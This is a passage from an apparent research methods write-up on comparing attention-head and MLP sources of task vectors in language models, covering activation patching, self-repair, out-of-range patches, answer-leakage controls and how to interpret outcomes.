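The direct effect is 0.10 and the indirect effect is 0.10, so the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.20. A vector made only from the MLP outputs would probably do poorly here, even though 75% of the heads' effect depends on MLPs. If the last run had given a rise of 0.30, there would be no interaction, and the MLP outputs would be a promising source.

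Measuring effects in probabilities can also make two components seem to interact when they don't. Suppose the right answer's score (logit) is 3 below its only competitor's, and two components each add 2 to it. Either one alone raises the right answer's probability from 5% to 27%, but both together raise it to 73%. That gain is 24 percentage points more than the two separate gains combined, even though the components' effects on the score simply add up. It's therefore better to repeat the calculation with the logit difference, the right answer's score minus a competitor's. Zhang and Nanda recommend this measure, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. They also warn that a patch that only damages the model can raise the logit difference by lowering the competitor's score, so accuracy is still worth reporting.

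Freezing MLPs is an established test for factual recall. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", and then restored one internal state at a time in GPT-2 XL. When the MLPs at the subject's last token were frozen, restoring the early layers lost its effect. Freezing attention produced no similar change. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the test in GPT-J, and freezing the MLPs again made a large difference, so the test also works in a model that runs attention and MLP blocks in parallel.

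However, these results don't show that MLPs represent tasks. Meng and colleagues found that MLP outputs had a larger average effect than attention at the subject's last token (up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6). But attention was more important at the last token of the prompt, where researchers extract task vectors.

The size of the MLP effect also depends on how you corrupt the prompt. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another instead of adding noise, the peak for MLPs in GPT-2 XL was a fifth to a half as high. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, though, replacing words gave the sharper peak. For task vectors, a good second method is to replace the examples with those of another task that has the same inputs, such as French translations instead of antonyms. This keeps the prompt natural and supplies a competing answer for computing the logit difference.

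It is also possible to measure how much of an MLP's task signal comes from the function-vector heads. Patch only those heads into shuffled prompts, and record the average change $\Delta m_\ell$ in a later MLP's output. Then compare it with the MLP's full difference between good and shuffled prompts:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\Delta m_\ell \cdot d^{\,t}_\ell}{\lVert d^{\,t}_\ell \rVert^2}$$

A value near 1 means that the MLP is mostly processing the output of these heads, while a value near 0 means that its task information comes from elsewhere, such as other heads. This measure is a proposal, and it does not measure the quality of the task vector. An MLP with a value of 1 could still supply a better vector than the heads if later blocks can use its output more easily.

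Patching heads and MLPs together, as well as separately, is also worthwhile because joint patching can make interactions easier to see. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) compared the two approaches for pairs of attention outputs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of 185 runs, joint patching made a predicted interaction more than ten times as visible as separate patching did. But real interactions can be small. In the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for the task about names, changing one head altered a later head's effect by only 2.6% in the median run.

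### Self-repair after removing a component

A researcher might also remove an MLP and check whether the model can still do the task. A small drop in performance is weak evidence that the MLP is unimportant, because other components can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents this in language models recalling facts, and Heimersheim and Nanda report its estimate that these backups replace about 70% of what was lost. If an MLP adds 2 points to the right answer's score and backups restore 1.4, removing it appears to lower the score by only 0.6. *The Hydra Effect* also describes MLPs that partly erase what earlier layers wrote, and removing one of these can make the model look better.

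Layer normalization is one cause of self-repair. If removing a component makes the residual stream 10% shorter, normalization scales up everything that remains by 11%. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), this effect alone can offset around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, and later MLPs and heads also compensate for some of the loss.

Removing more components doesn't always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with outputs from prompts containing other names. Performance on the task about names fell less than when they replaced only the 26 heads in the known circuit for that task. So if removing ten heads seems to do more damage than removing ten groups of neurons, the model may have better backups for the neurons. Reporting each unit's direct effect on the answer's score, before other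 components can compensate, makes this difference in backups easier to detect.

The value used to replace a component's output also affects the result. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish between deleting information and misleading later layers. They searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. For the median component in GPT-2 small, this constant did 11% as much damage as zeros and 33% as much as the component's average output. Most of the damage measured with zeros or averages may therefore come from misleading later layers. In the mediation test, freezing each MLP at its own value from the same prompt reduces this problem, although the frozen outputs still conflict with the patched heads.

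### Patches that take the model out of its normal range

Averaging and recombining activations can produce states that never occur in an ordinary run. Suppose the values of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at zero. One prompt gives (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9). Copying the first neuron's value from the first prompt into the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle, at 1.27 from the center. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple setting like this, patching enough pairs of activations is certain to produce such states. Patching a group of neurons may be more likely to cause this problem than patching a whole MLP, because the patched neurons can conflict with the unpatched neurons in the same MLP.

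A patch can put the model in an unusual state, which isn't necessarily harmful but can produce the right answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built such routes into four language models so that they would know exactly when a patch relied on one. Measuring how far the patched state was from natural ones detected these cases worse than chance on a pronoun task. A better check was to limit each later MLP neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same output, and see whether the patch still produced the answer. This identified most of the false successes, unless the hidden route kept every neuron within its usual range.

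For task vectors, the natural range can come from prompts with correct examples of the same task. If the vector stops working when the neurons are kept within that range, it probably doesn't work the way in-context learning does. This check is especially important for trained weights. In the pronoun task, when Liu and Chen trained a patch on models with detectable hidden routes, 81–100% of its successes relied mostly on those routes. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their range, so the problem may be rare without such routes.

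### Ruling out leaked answers

An MLP vector could do well by promoting the answers it was extracted from, like the lookup table that promoted Paris and Lima over Nairobi. To prevent this, the answers should be split into extraction and test sets before extraction. A test answer such as Nairobi shouldn't appear in the extraction prompts, either as an example or as the answer to a query. Inputs that share an answer, such as all Spanish-speaking countries, have to stay on the same side of the split.

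This doesn't stop the vector from promoting capitals in general. To measure how far that alone could go, run the model without examples and choose the most probable answer from the list $Y_t$ of all the task's answers:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in Y_t} f(x)[y]$$

If GPT-J gets 70% of capitals right this way, a vector that scores 65% might only be making the model name a capital. In classification, where the labels are the same in every prompt, a similar baseline adds a separate trained constant to each label's score.

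Other controls test whether the contents of the vector matter:

- Random vectors of the same length show what any disturbance of that size does. They are a weak control, because most random directions have little effect on later blocks. A vector from another task with the same format is a harder test.
- A method that rescales the model's own outputs also needs a run with trained scalars and no vector.
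- Trained weights could learn the task themselves, even if the averages contain nothing about it. Saglam and colleagues trained on 10,000 samples per task, in batches of 256 prompts. Training the weights again on averages from unrelated tasks would test for this. If accuracy stays high, the task information is in the weights.

### Which tasks and models to test

Capitals and antonyms aren't enough, because the two sources may have different strengths. A reasonable set of tests would include the following:

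| Test | Why include it |
|---|---|
| Abstractive tasks (capitals) and extractive tasks (last item in a list) | MLPs may help only when the answer has to come from the weights |
| Several inputs with one answer (country to language) | a fixed shift fits these relations poorly |
| Relations that run both ways (antonyms) | no fixed shift can turn each word into the other |
| Regression on numbers | there is no list of likely answers to promote |
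| Natural text, multiple choice and other languages | the vector may contain the prompt's format |
| A sequential and a parallel model | the MLP receives the attention output at different times |

For regression, it helps to compare a task vector's error with the errors of random predictions and ordinary in-context learning. In the small models of *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, the mean squared error was about 1.2 for random predictions and about 0.25 with a task vector.

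The results of Opiełka and colleagues are a good reason to vary the prompt format. In models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, an antonym vector from French prompts made French antonyms more likely, and one from multiple-choice prompts mostly promoted an opening bracket. Heads selected because they represented a relation consistently across formats produced smaller gains but transferred better. An MLP vector might likewise do worse than the function vector in the original format but better in others.

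Testing a vector on natural text can also reveal side effects. When Todd and colleagues added the English-to-French vector to a sentence about synonyms for "link", GPT-J gave the French word and then translated the sentence itself.

Llama 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B are a convenient pair for comparing block designs. Both have 32 blocks with 32 heads each. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) uses 20 heads for the function vector and injects it at layer 11 in both models. Dividing each MLP into 32 groups gives 1,024 units in either model. The models also differ in their training data and type of MLP, so a difference in results wouldn't prove that block design is the cause. In Pythia, comparing each block's heads with the next block's MLP would be a further check.

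A smaller lead in accuracy takes more queries to confirm. When accuracy is near 60%, a 3-point lead equals two standard errors only with about 2,100 separate queries per vector. Testing both vectors on the same queries lowers that number, but a task with 200 countries is still too small, so the main result should combine many tasks. Todd and colleagues used five random seeds. Each new seed should change the extraction prompts, the split between extraction and test answers, and the grouping of neurons.

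### What the results would mean

Deciding before running the test how to interpret the results makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. That includes choosing the smallest lead that counts, for example 3 points.

| Result | What it favors |
|---|---|
| The MLP vector wins on unseen answers, with matched units, length and tuning, in both block designs, and beats the answer-list baseline | MLPs |
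| The MLP vector wins only when injected late | MLPs for carrying out a task's last step, but not for identifying the task |
| The MLP vector wins in Llama 2 but not in Pythia | neither yet, since the timing of the MLP may explain the lead |
| The head vector wins, and freezing MLPs removes most of its effect | heads as the source, with MLPs needed to use the vector |
| The head vector wins, and freezing MLPs changes little | heads, with little help from MLPs |
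| Five heads and five groups of neurons together beat ten of either | a combination |
| The winner changes with the type of task | neither in general |
| Neither vector beats the answer-list baseline or vectors from other tasks | neither |

The combined vector must have the same total number of units and trained weights as the vectors it is compared with, or it could perform better just by being larger.

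The comparison might also give different results for trained and untrained vectors. If the MLP vector performs better when units are selected using the AIE, but the head vector performs equally well once the weights are trained, then the heads' outputs contain enough task information and the AIE-based method selected or combined them badly. MLPs would still be the more practical source for an untrained vector, but they wouldn't hold a stronger representation of the task.
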